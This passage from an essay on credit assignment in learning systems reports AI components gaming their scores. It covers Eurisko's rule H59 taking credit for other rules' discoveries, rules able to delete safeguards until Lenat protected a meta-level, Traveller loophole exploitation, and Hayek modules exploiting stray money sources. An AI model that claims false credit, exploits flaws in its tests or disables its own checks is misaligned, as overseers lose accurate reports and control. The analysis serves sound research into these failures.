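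*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, gives a slightly different version. In it, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their MyCreator slots. In both versions the rule contributed nothing, and it put its name only on successes, so it received no blame for failures.

A rule can end up taking credit for other rules' discoveries without having an aim or any representation of the scoring system. In Lenat's log, random changes can alter the name in a credit label like any other code. At task 153 the program modified a copy of H1, and the resulting code credited its proposals to a different copy, H1-2. Other changes in the same run rewrote a copy's Worth directly, from 705 to 291 in one case and from 707 to 127 in another. If enough such changes occur, some rule will credit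 itself with work it didn't do, and its score will rise.

### One false claimant among five rules

Suppose rules A, B, C and D produce four, three, two and one valuable conjectures in a round, and a fifth rule, X, produces none. Each conjecture earns one point of credit, split equally among the rules named as its discoverers. Rules are copied exactly, in proportion to their credit, and the library stays at five rules. If X adds its name to every conjecture, it gets half the credit.

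| Rule | Valuable conjectures | Credit, accurate records | Copies | Credit, with X's claims | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Let u be the number of valuable conjectures a rule produces. With accurate records, Cov(w, u) is +1, so the average contribution rises from 2 to 3. When the records include X's claims, the covariance is −0.5, so the average falls from 2 to 1.5. X grows from a fifth of the library to half in one round.

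If every copy of X also adds its name to every conjecture, their share rises to 71 percent in the second round and 78 percent in the third, then levels off at 80 percent. The average contribution settles at 0.8. Selection among A to D still favours the better rules throughout. On average, one rule in five remains a contributor, because a true discoverer keeps the same share of the credit as each false claimant. In a library this small, though, chance could easily remove the last contributor.

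The copy numbers are the same if every named discoverer gets full credit, so that A to D keep their original points and X gets 10. A false claim can therefore displace other rules without reducing their points.

The conjectures are valuable, but the record of what produced them is wrong, so better tests of the conjectures wouldn't help either. This is a failure of credit assignment, whereas the date converter's high score came from a poor test.

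Lenat reported H59's Worth but not how many descendants it had. Such a score would tend to cause the displacement in the example if nobody intervened, but Lenat did. Eurisko was in effect a lone agent, so the correction had to come from him.

### The protected layer

Lenat found this kind of cheating "particularly difficult to prevent". The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would have had access to any safeguard he added. Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, explains that this openness was deliberate. The program was supposed to adapt itself to each new field, so it stored nearly all of its machinery in the same form as facts about mathematics or circuits, and the same functions could edit both.

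A safeguard written as an ordinary rule could remove the names of rules that did not contribute to a conjecture, but another rule could lower the safeguard's Worth, delete it, or change its conditions so that it never ran. Any variant of H59 that happened to do one of these things would keep its false credit, so selection would favour that variant. The safeguard would also make no discoveries of its own, so it would have the usual problem of a helpful component in a lone agent.

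Lenat finally moved a small "meta-level" of code to where the rest of the system could not modify it, so a rule could no longer raise its score by rewriting that code. Eurisko could no longer improve the code either, but this was probably a small loss. Lenat had originally made the control code editable for that purpose, and he reports that the program's attempts always resulted in bugs.

Protecting the code that calculates a score doesn't guarantee that the score measures contribution. The calculation also needs information about which rules took part and how much each one mattered. In the log, H7 gets credit for the searches that found examples of primes, even numbers and odd numbers, although it only detected that the examples were missing. That may be a fair reward for a useful suggestion, but a rule that made obvious suggestions about promising concepts could collect credit too, without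 touching any protected code. Classifier systems address this problem by making rules give up some of their strength when they act.

The scoring code needed protection, and so did Lisp, the programming language Eurisko was written in. When Lenat had Eurisko work on Lisp, it began overwriting basic data that the language relied on. He found that hard to prevent too.

### The rule against machine-made rules

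During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko created another heuristic, under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. Eurisko happened to choose this heuristic as one of the first to delete. In Richard Forsyth's retelling, which Kenyon quotes, it was the first.

H59 raised its own score at the expense of other rules, whereas this rule lowered the fitness of a whole class that included itself. The outcome depended on when the rule was deleted. If Eurisko had deleted it last, the program would already have lost everything it had learned, including the lessons from H12. The rule would have been more dangerous if it had exempted itself or if a person had typed it in.

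### Winning the Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for exploiting a different set of rules, those of the war game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spend an imaginary budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fight other fleets. Lenat added 146 units describing the game and supplied a conventional starting design of about twenty large ships. Eurisko modified the fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for general rules that explained why the winners had won.

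The fleet it took to the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also exploited oddities in the game:

- A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so ships that needed 99 people carried 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.
- Most ships had a single laser, which was of no use in combat but absorbed damage.
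- One tiny ship was almost impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, it could hold the line alone while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could begin again.

The fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, for example by banning repairs, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

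Lenat admits that these discoveries were mostly loopholes with little relevance to real naval design. But his stated goal was to win the tournament. A design rule scored well if it helped a fleet win simulated battles under the tournament's rules, which was close to what he wanted. The program defeated the game designers' intentions, not his. H59, by contrast, raised its score without helping Eurisko or Lenat.

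Eurisko also kept the parts of a fleet working together by comparing whole fleets, much as Muir compared whole cages. One ship carried a huge, easily aimed gun and no armour. Any normal warship would have destroyed it quickly, so a contest between individual ships would have eliminated it. It stayed in the fleet because it could hit an enemy's tiny evasive ship, if the enemy had one.

Credit for the wins was less clear inside the program. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships that carried them kept losing to heavy armour. Eurisko instead produced a rule that weapons unable to hit anything at one of the game's ranges are usually not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought the rule was good even though it missed the main problem with energy guns.

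### How good the evidence is

Sceptics have suggested that Lenat won the tournaments himself and used Eurisko mainly as a simulator. He never claimed that the program won alone, and split the credit at about 60 percent for himself and 40 percent for Eurisko. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. His judgement therefore helped determine which heuristics were kept, so the run doesn't show how the library would have developed under the program's own scores.

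The outline of the 1981 story is fairly well supported. Johnson's figure of some 10,000 battles fits the 1,300 hours of computing that Lenat reports, at about eight minutes a battle. A Traveller magazine also printed the winning fleet. The 1982 victory is harder to check. Some 35 years later, a player named Pete tried to reconstruct both tournaments. He had the 1981 fleet but was still looking for the 1982 one, and he suspected that special rules had applied that year.

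Eurisko was also much less productive at breeding rules than its tournament results might suggest. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Lenat counted 200 interesting new concepts but only 11 valuable new heuristics. Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning heuristics by discovery was much harder than expected.

For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could examine the program, and he said he had kept no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) describes finding the files in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death, when they were no longer password-protected. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version (*EURISKO*) that runs on a revived form of the original Lisp system. White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes.

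The recovered material shows that Eurisko existed and could modify its own rules, both of which had been doubted. The 1981 log also confirms that rules wrote names into credit labels and that mutation could change those names, so H59 could plausibly have arisen this way. But the account of H59 comes only from Lenat, directly or through Johnson, and neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports a run in which such a rule reappeared. A run without one would be weak evidence against Lenat's account, because Eurisko chose many of its changes at random.

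## Rules that compete for payment: classifier systems and artificial economies

In Eurisko, H59 could claim credit without giving anything up. The American computer scientist John Holland, by contrast, designed programs in which a rule has to pay each time it acts. It gets the money back only if the rules that act after it, or the outside world, pay for the result. Holland introduced this family of programs in 1976 (Bull, 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*). Their rules, called classifiers, have the form "IF condition THEN action", for example "IF the column contains slashes THEN read it as a date".

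Each rule has a strength, which is both its score and its money. When the conditions of several rules match the current situation, each bids a fixed fraction of its strength, and high bidders get to act. Occasionally a genetic algorithm, which Holland also invented, breeds the rules. It copies strong ones, swaps pieces between the copies, makes random changes and deletes weak rules to make room.

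### The bucket brigade

Many tasks take several steps before any reward arrives, and the last rule to act may have contributed little. Holland therefore had each winning rule pay its bid to the rule that had acted just before it and set up the situation. He called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

In a simple example, three rules, A, B and C, always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. C receives a reward of 100 from outside, and A's payment leaves the system because no rule acts before A.

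| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward raises C's strength in the first episode, B's in the second and A's in the third. If the sequence continues, all three level off at 1,000, where each pays out 100 and takes in 100 per episode. No part of the program has to store the whole sequence, and a rule that only sets up later rules can still maintain its strength. A lone agent needs this kind of credit assignment if its helpful components are to survive. But the reward's effect moves back only one rule per episode, so long chains learn slowly, and one unreliable link cuts off payments to every rule before it.

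Holland's first classifier program, CS-1, used a simpler scheme. At the end of an episode, it credited the rules that had acted. This works quickly on short tasks but also rewards rules that acted without contributing to the result.

### Breeding single rules or whole rule sets

Researchers call Holland's design, in which each rule has its own fitness, the Michigan approach, after the university where he worked. The Pittsburgh approach breeds complete rule sets and gives each set one fitness. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, note that this makes credit assignment much simpler, because the program doesn't have to work out how much credit each rule deserves. In the two-level Price equation, the Michigan design has only the within-agent term and the Pittsburgh design has only the between-agent term.

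Pittsburgh systems are simpler, but they need more computing time and provide less information about each rule. A population of 50 rule sets needs 50 times as many trial runs per round as a single set. Each score also covers many rules. If a set has 20 rules that contribute independently and equally to its score, each accounts for a twentieth of the score's variation, so the correlation between one rule's quality and the set's score is only about 0.22. Useless rules can survive because they belong to a good set, and designers have to stop the sets from growing.

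A Michigan system needs only one rule set and learns something about individual rules on every step, but its rules compete with the same rules they need to cooperate with. Hayashi and Suematsu, in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs*, list the conflict between a rule's strength and the performance of the rule set among the reasons classifier systems had come to seem disappointing by the late 1990s. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, had tried to get the benefits of both designs with RUDI, a system that assigned credit to single rules as well as to whole sets.

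### Strong overgeneral rules

The conflict is easiest to see in a task with two equally common situations, P and Q. Action 1 is correct in P and pays 1,000, action 2 is correct in Q and pays 100, and wrong actions pay nothing. A rule's strength here is its average payoff. The two rules to compare are a broad one that always recommends action 1 and a specialist that recommends action 2 in Q.

| Rule | Payoff in P | Payoff in Q | Strength |
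|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| In Q, take action 2 | does not apply | 100 | 100 |

In Q, the broad rule bids five times as much as the specialist, although the broad rule is always wrong there and the specialist is always right. The system averages 500 per step when it could average 550. If the genetic algorithm copies rules in proportion to strength, the broad rule also gets five times as many copies, so the specialist may disappear.

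Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls such rules strong overgenerals and considers them the Achilles' heel of systems that breed by strength. His analysis traces them to what he calls bias in the reward function, meaning that correct actions pay more in some situations than in others. If the broad rule is right a fraction p of the time and earns R when it is right, it displaces a specialist worth r whenever

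p R > r

With p at one half, the broad rule beats the specialist only if R is more than twice r. If the reward for every correct action were 1,000, the specialist would have a strength of 1,000 and the broad rule would lose.

A designer can therefore prevent the problem in one-step tasks by giving every correct answer the same reward, but then the system can't learn that some answers matter more. In tasks with many steps, equal rewards aren't possible. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000 and each step of delay reduces its value by 10 percent. The correct move is worth 1,000 one step from the goal but only 387 ten steps away. A broad rule that moves correctly at the near point but one step backwards at the far point earns 1,000 and 314. Its average of 657 beats the 387 earned by a specialist rule that moves correctly at the far point. Kovacs concludes that every non-trivial sequential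 task has a highly biased value function, which measures how much future reward each action leads to.

The broad rule's survival also depends on which rules receive the payoff. A new specialist for P with a strength of 1,000 would outbid the broad rule there. If only the winner collects, the broad rule then acts only in Q, where it earns nothing. If its strength moves a fifth of the way towards the latest payoff each time, it falls from 500 to below 100 in eight turns, and the specialist for Q takes over. But some systems pay every rule that recommended the chosen action. In those systems, the broad rule still collects 1,000 in P for agreeing with the specialist, so its strength stays near 500 and it keeps doing damage in Q.

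### Breeding for accuracy in XCS

Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, changed the basis for breeding rules from the payoff they receive to how accurately they predict it. The system uses the predictions themselves to choose actions. According to Bull, most modern classifier systems follow XCS.

In the example, the broad rule predicts 500 and misses by 500 every time, since the payoff is always 1,000 or 0. The specialist for Q correctly predicts 100. XCS therefore breeds the specialist, even though it earns a fifth as much as the broad rule on average. The system still prefers a payoff of 1,000 to one of 100 when both are available, because it chooses actions by their predicted payoff.

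A small loss of accuracy can greatly reduce a rule's fitness. Kovacs and his co-authors describe UCS, a relative of XCS that sorts examples into categories, in which a rule's fitness is its accuracy raised to a power. With a power of 10, a rule that is right 90 percent of the time has 35 percent of the fitness of one that is always right.

Selection for accuracy also favours rules that correctly predict no reward. Taking action 1 in Q always gives a reward of 0, so a rule that predicts 0 is fully accurate. XCS therefore tends to build a complete map of the reward for every action in every situation. In the example, the map needs four rules, though two would be enough to act correctly. The extra rules take up space, but they let the system recognise a bad action without trying it again. Wilson also had XCS breed from the rules that apply to the current situation. Of two equally accurate rules,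 the broader one applies more often and gets more chances to breed, so the system favours rules that are as general as they can be without losing accuracy.

Kovacs found that XCS has its own version of the problem, which he calls fit overgenerals. They depend on payoffs being noisier in some situations than in others. Suppose an action pays 0 or 400 at random in a noisy situation, and always 150 in a steady one. A specialist rule for the noisy situation predicts the correct average, 200, but is off by 200 every time. A broad rule covering both situations predicts 175 and is off by about 113 on average, because its errors in the steady situation are small. The broad rule therefore looks more accurate, even though the specialist's prediction could not be improved. If another action in the noisy situation always pays 190, a system that relies on the broad rule will choose that action, because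 190 is more than the 175 the rule predicts, and lose 10 on average.

In a tool library, breeding by accuracy stops unequal payoffs from distorting selection but lets unequal noise distort it instead. Which distortion is worse depends on the tasks.

### Property rights and conserved money

Eric Baum, then at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought that classifier systems failed for an economic reason. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, set out three conditions for an economy of program modules:

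1. Some module owns everything of value.
2. Modules trade only voluntarily.
3. Trade conserves money, so that whatever one module pays, another receives.

Holland's systems don't enforce property rights. Many rules can be active at the same time and share the reward, so none of them owns it. If four rules share a reward of 100, each gets 25. A fifth rule that joins in and reduces the reward to 80 gets 16, even though the system loses 20. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture until the pasture is ruined. They also count Eurisko among the systems without enforced property rights. H59 is an example of what can go wrong in such a system.

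Under their three conditions, a chain of modules can't make money out of nothing. If the winning bids are b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₖ, and the world pays R at the end, the profits add up to

(b₂ − b₁) + (b₃ − b₂) + … + (R − bₖ) = R − b₁

Every payment between the first one and the final reward cancels out. Suppose the best module can turn the current state into one that the next buyer values at 80, and bids close to 80 for the chance to do so. A newcomer has to outbid it, and will profit only if it can produce a state worth more than its own bid. Baum had made the same point in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, saying that new modules can enter the market only if they have a greater expected value than their direct competitors.

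The argument depends on modules bidding sensibly, which randomly generated code doesn't do. Baum and Durdanovic relied on selection to correct this. A module that bids too much eventually goes broke, and one that bids too little loses the auction.

### Hayek in the blocks world

Hayek, a program named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, auctions ownership of the entire world to one module at a time. Each module runs its code on a simulation of the current state and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate or its whole wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward from the world plus the winning bid in the next auction.

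Wealth also determines which modules reproduce. In every auction, a module with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the starting capital, and from then on takes about a tenth of the copy's profit. Hayek charges a very small tax on computing time and deletes any module whose wealth falls below the starting capital. The library has no fixed size, since modules stay as long as they have been profitable.

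The main test was a version of the blocks world, an old exercise in AI. The program has to copy the pattern of one stack of coloured blocks onto a second stack by moving one block at a time among three stacks. The program earns a reward only if the copy is complete when it announces that it has finished. With three colours there are about 10⁹⁵ possible patterns 200 blocks high, so the program cannot memorise the answers.

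After about a week of training on a 1990s desktop computer, Hayek solved 100-block problems nearly every time, and in its best run it solved almost 90 percent of 200-block problems. Hundreds of modules acted in sequence on a single problem, with a reward only at the end, whereas classifier systems had rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

The population had settled into three types, a sensible division of labour that nobody had programmed. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of shuffling blocks and adding to the copy. "Closers" signalled that the job was finished. Nearly all of them bid in proportion to the number of correct blocks they would leave behind, so whichever stacker made the most progress won the next auction.

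Hayek had help from a ready-made function in its language that counts how many blocks of the copy are correct from the bottom up. Without that function, it learned an approximate version and solved problems of about 50 blocks. It found the exact function when given an extra instruction that made random choices, but the runs were so much slower that it reached only 20 blocks in a week.

The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried did far worse. A neural network reached eight blocks with the counting function and four without it. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, solved 70 percent of three-block problems and 30 percent of four-block ones. Planning programs are a closer comparison. One had solved a 100-block stacking problem in 11 minutes, but it was told the goal, and its blocks all started unstacked on the table.

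Baum and Durdanovic then broke their own rules to see what would happen:

- When they chose the auction winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, Hayek never solved problems of more than six blocks. They see this as a violation of property rights, because an owner can no longer keep the world by outbidding everyone.
- When money entered from outside, sometimes through a bug, modules that exploited the source took over and cooperation on the real task disappeared.
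- When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into almost random modules.

The second result is the most convincing, since the modules had raised their score without doing the work, as H59 had. The first is harder to interpret because random auctions weaken ownership but also let poor modules act. Under any system of property rights, that would hurt performance on a task that needs hundreds of good moves in a row.

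Sound accounting didn't solve the problem of finding good modules. On Rubik's cube, Hayek learned to unscramble 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns but only 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. Every version of the experiment stopped improving after a few days. The closer a cube is to solved, the longer the sequence of turns needed to improve it without undoing earlier work, and mutation almost never produced sequences that long.

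Baum and Durdanovic also tried paying modules to create other modules. A creator received a share of its creations' profits, as did the holder of the rights to any code the creator had modified. The system performed 30 to 50 percent better than a control that replaced the creators' products with mutated modules, so the creators did learn something. But they took so much computing time that the system did no better than Hayek without them.

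Hayek's payments also limit the kinds of program it can hold. A module loses money unless the next winner, on average, bids more than the module did. Human programmers often give the highest priority to a rule that should act first, such as an emergency check. In Hayek, such a rule would have to outbid the modules that act after it, so it would run out of money.

### Auctions with a proof

The Hayek system worked in the blocks world, but Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that it or any other earlier bidding scheme should find the best behaviour. Each component of their system, which they call a primitive, has a fixed way of changing the state and a learned policy for deciding how much to bid. The system trains the bidding policies instead of breeding and deleting modules.

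They replaced Hayek's auction with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In Hayek, a module that bids exactly what a state is worth to it gains nothing by winning, so it has a reason to bid less. In a Vickrey auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays. Bidding the true value is best whatever the others do, because a higher bid risks winning at a loss and a lower one risks missing a profitable purchase.

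Honest bidding always picks the best action if each primitive's valuation is the total future reward that would follow from its acting now. But that figure isn't known in advance, so Chang and colleagues used the resale price instead, which is the immediate reward plus the highest bid in the next auction, slightly discounted. This weakens the result, because a primitive's best bid now depends on later bids. Honest bidding is then only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no primitive can gain by changing its own bidding alone. There may be other equilibria, including price bubbles in which each primitive pays too much because it can resell to another that also pays too much.

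The second-price rule also creates money. If the top two bids are 90 and 70, the seller receives 90 but the buyer pays only 70, so the rule adds 20 to the economy. Chang and colleagues fixed this by giving every primitive a clone that values each state identically. The two highest bids are then equal, and the buyer pays what the seller receives. In their experiments, the version that conserved credit performed best, which supports Baum's emphasis on conserving money, though his system was quite different. The proof shows that good behaviour is stable once every primitive bids correctly, but not that the primitives will learn to bid correctly.

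*Economy of Minds* (2026) adapts Hayek to language models. Every member of its population uses the same fixed model but has its own prompt, wealth, bid and test for when to take part. Members buy the right to act from one another, and the population evolves between tasks. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports tests of groups of 10 to 17 members. One group's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57 percent. That gain is measured from the group's own starting point, so it doesn't separate the effect of the payments from that of better prompts.

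### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can work out every logical consequence of what it knows. Offered a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of a very remote binary digit of π, such an agent calculates the digit before choosing. A real agent can't, and it seems sensible for it to take the 0.6. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use an auction to explain in what sense this is rational for an agent that faces a long series of such choices.

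In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, which are procedures that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. Write eₜ for the agent's estimate in round t, rₜ for the reward and hₜ for a hypothesis's promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

1. It doesn't overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ is at most zero in the long run.
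2. It covers every hypothesis on the list. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the running total of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent turns it down.

The agent may ignore a high promise only if it has a growing record of broken promises from the same hypothesis. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure amount x, which varies, and a remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns more than promised on average, so the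 estimate must also approach at least one half. Because the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two on average, which it can do only by taking x when x is above one half and the digit when x is below.

Oesterheld and colleagues show why an agent should not simply follow the hypothesis that has earned the most. Suppose one policy always takes the largest amount on offer, and another takes the smallest amount above one half if there is one. If the agent tests the first mainly in rounds where every option is poor, and the second mainly in good rounds, the worse policy will have the better record. Promises correct for this, because a hypothesis can promise little in a poor round and keep its promise. XCS separates accuracy from payoff for a similar reason, but it also breeds rules that accurately predict a low payoff, whereas the agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe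 can leave a hypothesis untested if it accurately promises little.

To prove that an agent can meet both requirements, they construct one. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the lower of its promise and its current wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

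The proof relies on two properties of the allowances. First, the total allowance per round, across all hypotheses, shrinks to zero. Since no hypothesis that has ever had money can go into debt, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation also shrinks to zero. Second, each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have less money than it promises, so it must have lost its allowance by promising more than it delivered.

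An allowance is a source of new money, and Hayek's modules exploited any such source. The allowance does no lasting harm here because it becomes negligible compared with the rewards, and it means that no hypothesis is ever deleted for good. A hypothesis that failed early, perhaps through bad luck, will eventually have enough money to try again, whereas Hayek removes a module once it has lost its capital.

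"Eventually" can be a very long time. With the allowance above and no winnings, the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to afford a bid of 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n i²) also satisfies the proof's conditions and reduces this to about 660 rounds, but by then the agent could have overestimated by as much as 0.12 per round on average. A designer can't have both quick retesting and a tight limit on overestimation, and the theory provides no guarantee for any particular round.

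Another limit of the theory is that an agent covering every hypothesis computable within a given time can't itself stay within that time, except in trivial cases, so it takes longer to run than the hypotheses it judges. The agent also considers only the current round, with no bucket brigade to pass credit back to a hypothesis that improves later choices. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different kind of auction might allow planning across several decisions.

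When two such agents play a game against each other, the criterion guarantees each only what it could secure against the worst opponent. They can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both more than this, so the criterion allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't require it.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better practical systems. The theory would not protect a system from a flawed score, because its criterion takes the reward as given. If a hypothesis promises a high reward and obtains it through a fault in the test, the promise still counts as kept, and the agent has to follow the hypothesis or earn as much in some other way.

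## Program code that spreads in genetic programming

Genetic programming breeds whole computer programs according to how well they perform, so code that does nothing can stay for as long as the rest of the program does well. It lacks the safeguard in Hayek, where a module went broke if it added nothing of value. Idle code accumulates in huge amounts, and researchers have used the Price equation both to explain the growth and to stop it.

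### Breeding programs by swapping branches

The computer usually stores each program as a tree, as Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, explain. In the tree for (x + 3) × y, the × is at the top, or root. Below it are + and y, and below the + are x and 3, which makes five nodes. A run starts with a population of small random trees and repeats three steps:

1. Run every program on a set of test cases and give it a score.
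2. Choose parents, often by tournament, which means drawing a few programs at random and taking the best scorer.
3. Make each child by crossover, which cuts a branch from one parent and puts a branch from another parent in its place.

Researchers in the field call the score "fitness", although it isn't a count of offspring.

One common test problem, the 6-multiplexer, has six binary inputs. Two form an address that selects one of the other four, and the program has to output the value of that input. A program's score is the number of the 64 possible input combinations it gets right.

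### Bloat

In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that their programs kept getting longer without getting better. Poli and colleagues define bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Not all growth is bloat, because small random programs may have to grow before they can solve anything. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read, and may do worse on new cases.

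Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, bred programs to steer a simulated ant along a trail of 89 food pellets on a 32-by-32 grid. They compared runs that selected programs by score with runs that ignored the score, and concluded that selecting by score causes programs to grow in size.

In a 2004 tutorial, Langdon gives growth rates for two other problems. In the first, ten runs each bred 50 programs for up to 600 generations to fit a polynomial formula. Nine of the runs bloated, and three of those reached the cap of a million nodes. The tenth got stuck in generation 7. On average the program trees gained 2.4 levels of branching per generation. In ten runs on the 6-multiplexer problem they gained 0.6 levels per generation, and by the end program size was growing roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.5, so doubling the number of generations makes programs about 2.8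 times as long. In both experiments, most generations produced no better program than the previous generation had.

Most of the added code has no effect. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, examined a perfect-scoring program from generation 400 of a 6-multiplexer run and found that 111 of its 15,495 instructions could affect the output. In a program from generation 500, 141 of 16,831 instructions could.

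### Size and the Price equation

Let ℓ be the number of nodes in a program and w its number of offspring, with half a child credited to each parent. The population stays the same size, so average fitness is 1 and the Price equation becomes

Δℓ̄ = Cov(w, ℓ) + E(w Δℓ)

When parents of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ nodes cross over, a branch of b nodes from the second replaces a branch of a nodes in the first, so the child has ℓ₁ − a + b nodes. If the parents swap roles with the same cutting points, the child has ℓ₂ − b + a nodes. The two possible children average (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2 nodes, the same as their parents. If both orders are equally likely, the expected transmission term is therefore zero, and average size changes as if selection alone were acting.

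Other ways of breeding do have a bias. Hoist mutation, for example, replaces a branch with a smaller piece of the same branch, so every child is shorter than its parent and the transmission term is negative.

With ordinary crossover, programs are expected to grow only if longer ones leave more offspring. Langdon plotted the covariance between length and number of offspring against the observed growth over 50 runs of another polynomial problem, and reports that it gives the change in average size from one generation to the next. The covariance depends on differences in score. In tournaments of seven, the top-ranked program has about seven times the average number of offspring, and the median program has about a ninth of the average. If every program scores the same, tournaments pick winners at random and the expected covariance is zero, however much the programs differ in length. *On The Nature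 Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites a consistent early finding by Walter Tackett that growth was proportional to the strength of selection, with no bloat when selection ignored the score.

### Why longer programs leave more offspring

The equation does not explain why size and fitness are correlated. One explanation is that inactive code protects a program from harmful swaps. Most swaps that change a program's behaviour make it worse. If 100 of a program's 200 nodes are active, about half of all random cuts hit active code, but if 100 of 10,000 are active, only 1 percent do. The longer program's children are more likely to work, so they leave more offspring. If this explanation is right, extra length spreads partly because it helps a program's descendants keep their scores, even though it adds nothing to the program's own score.

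Langdon and Poli argued in 1997 that programs grow because there are more long programs than short ones. With the multiplexer's six inputs and four logical operations, there are 144 possible programs with one operation, 6,912 with two and 414,720 with three. Beyond a certain length, the share of programs that compute any given function hardly changes as programs get longer, so most programs with a given score are long. A search that keeps finding new programs as good as the old ones will therefore mostly find longer ones.

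A later explanation, crossover bias, is that crossover doesn't change the average program size but produces many very small programs and a few large ones. Suppose 7-node parents produce children with 1, 5, 9 and 13 nodes, which still average 7. The 1-node program can't solve the problem, so it leaves no offspring, and the parents of the next generation average 9 nodes.

When Langdon turned selection off for many generations, average program size rose and fell apparently at random. This rules out the simplest version of the argument from numbers, in which random change alone makes programs longer because there are more long programs than short ones. Runs without selection can't show which of the explanations above is right, since all of them need selection.

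Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Genetic Programming Bloat with Dynamic Fitness*, tried penalizing children that performed the same as their parents. If protection were the only cause of bloat, a large penalty should have stopped the growth, because protection works by producing such children. But programs grew in every experiment, including separate ones in which the test cases kept changing.

The best evidence that extra code protects programs from damage comes from Langdon's 2017 runs, after nearly every program had reached a perfect score. In a typical run, 6,695 children of two perfect parents scored less than perfectly. For 90 percent of them, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. Damaging swaps also tended to remove more code than they added, but this had much less effect on the children's size. Selection was therefore removing small programs mainly because they were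 easier to break.

Much of the protection came from branches whose output is the same for every input, such as "x and not x", which is always 0. Almost any change inside such a branch leaves its output unchanged. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6 percent of crossovers changed only code inside these constant branches. About 0.4 percent of the children from those crossovers were damaged, compared with about 40 percent of the few children changed elsewhere.

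Crossover bias probably matters more earlier in a run, when many small programs can't solve the problem at all. Langdon found that tree sizes after 2,500 generations fairly closely matched the distribution predicted for random crossover. But programs also bloat when mutation replaces crossover, so crossover bias can't be the whole explanation. Poli and colleagues concluded in 2008 that no single theory accounted for all the observations. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still lists several theories, with protection among the most prominent.

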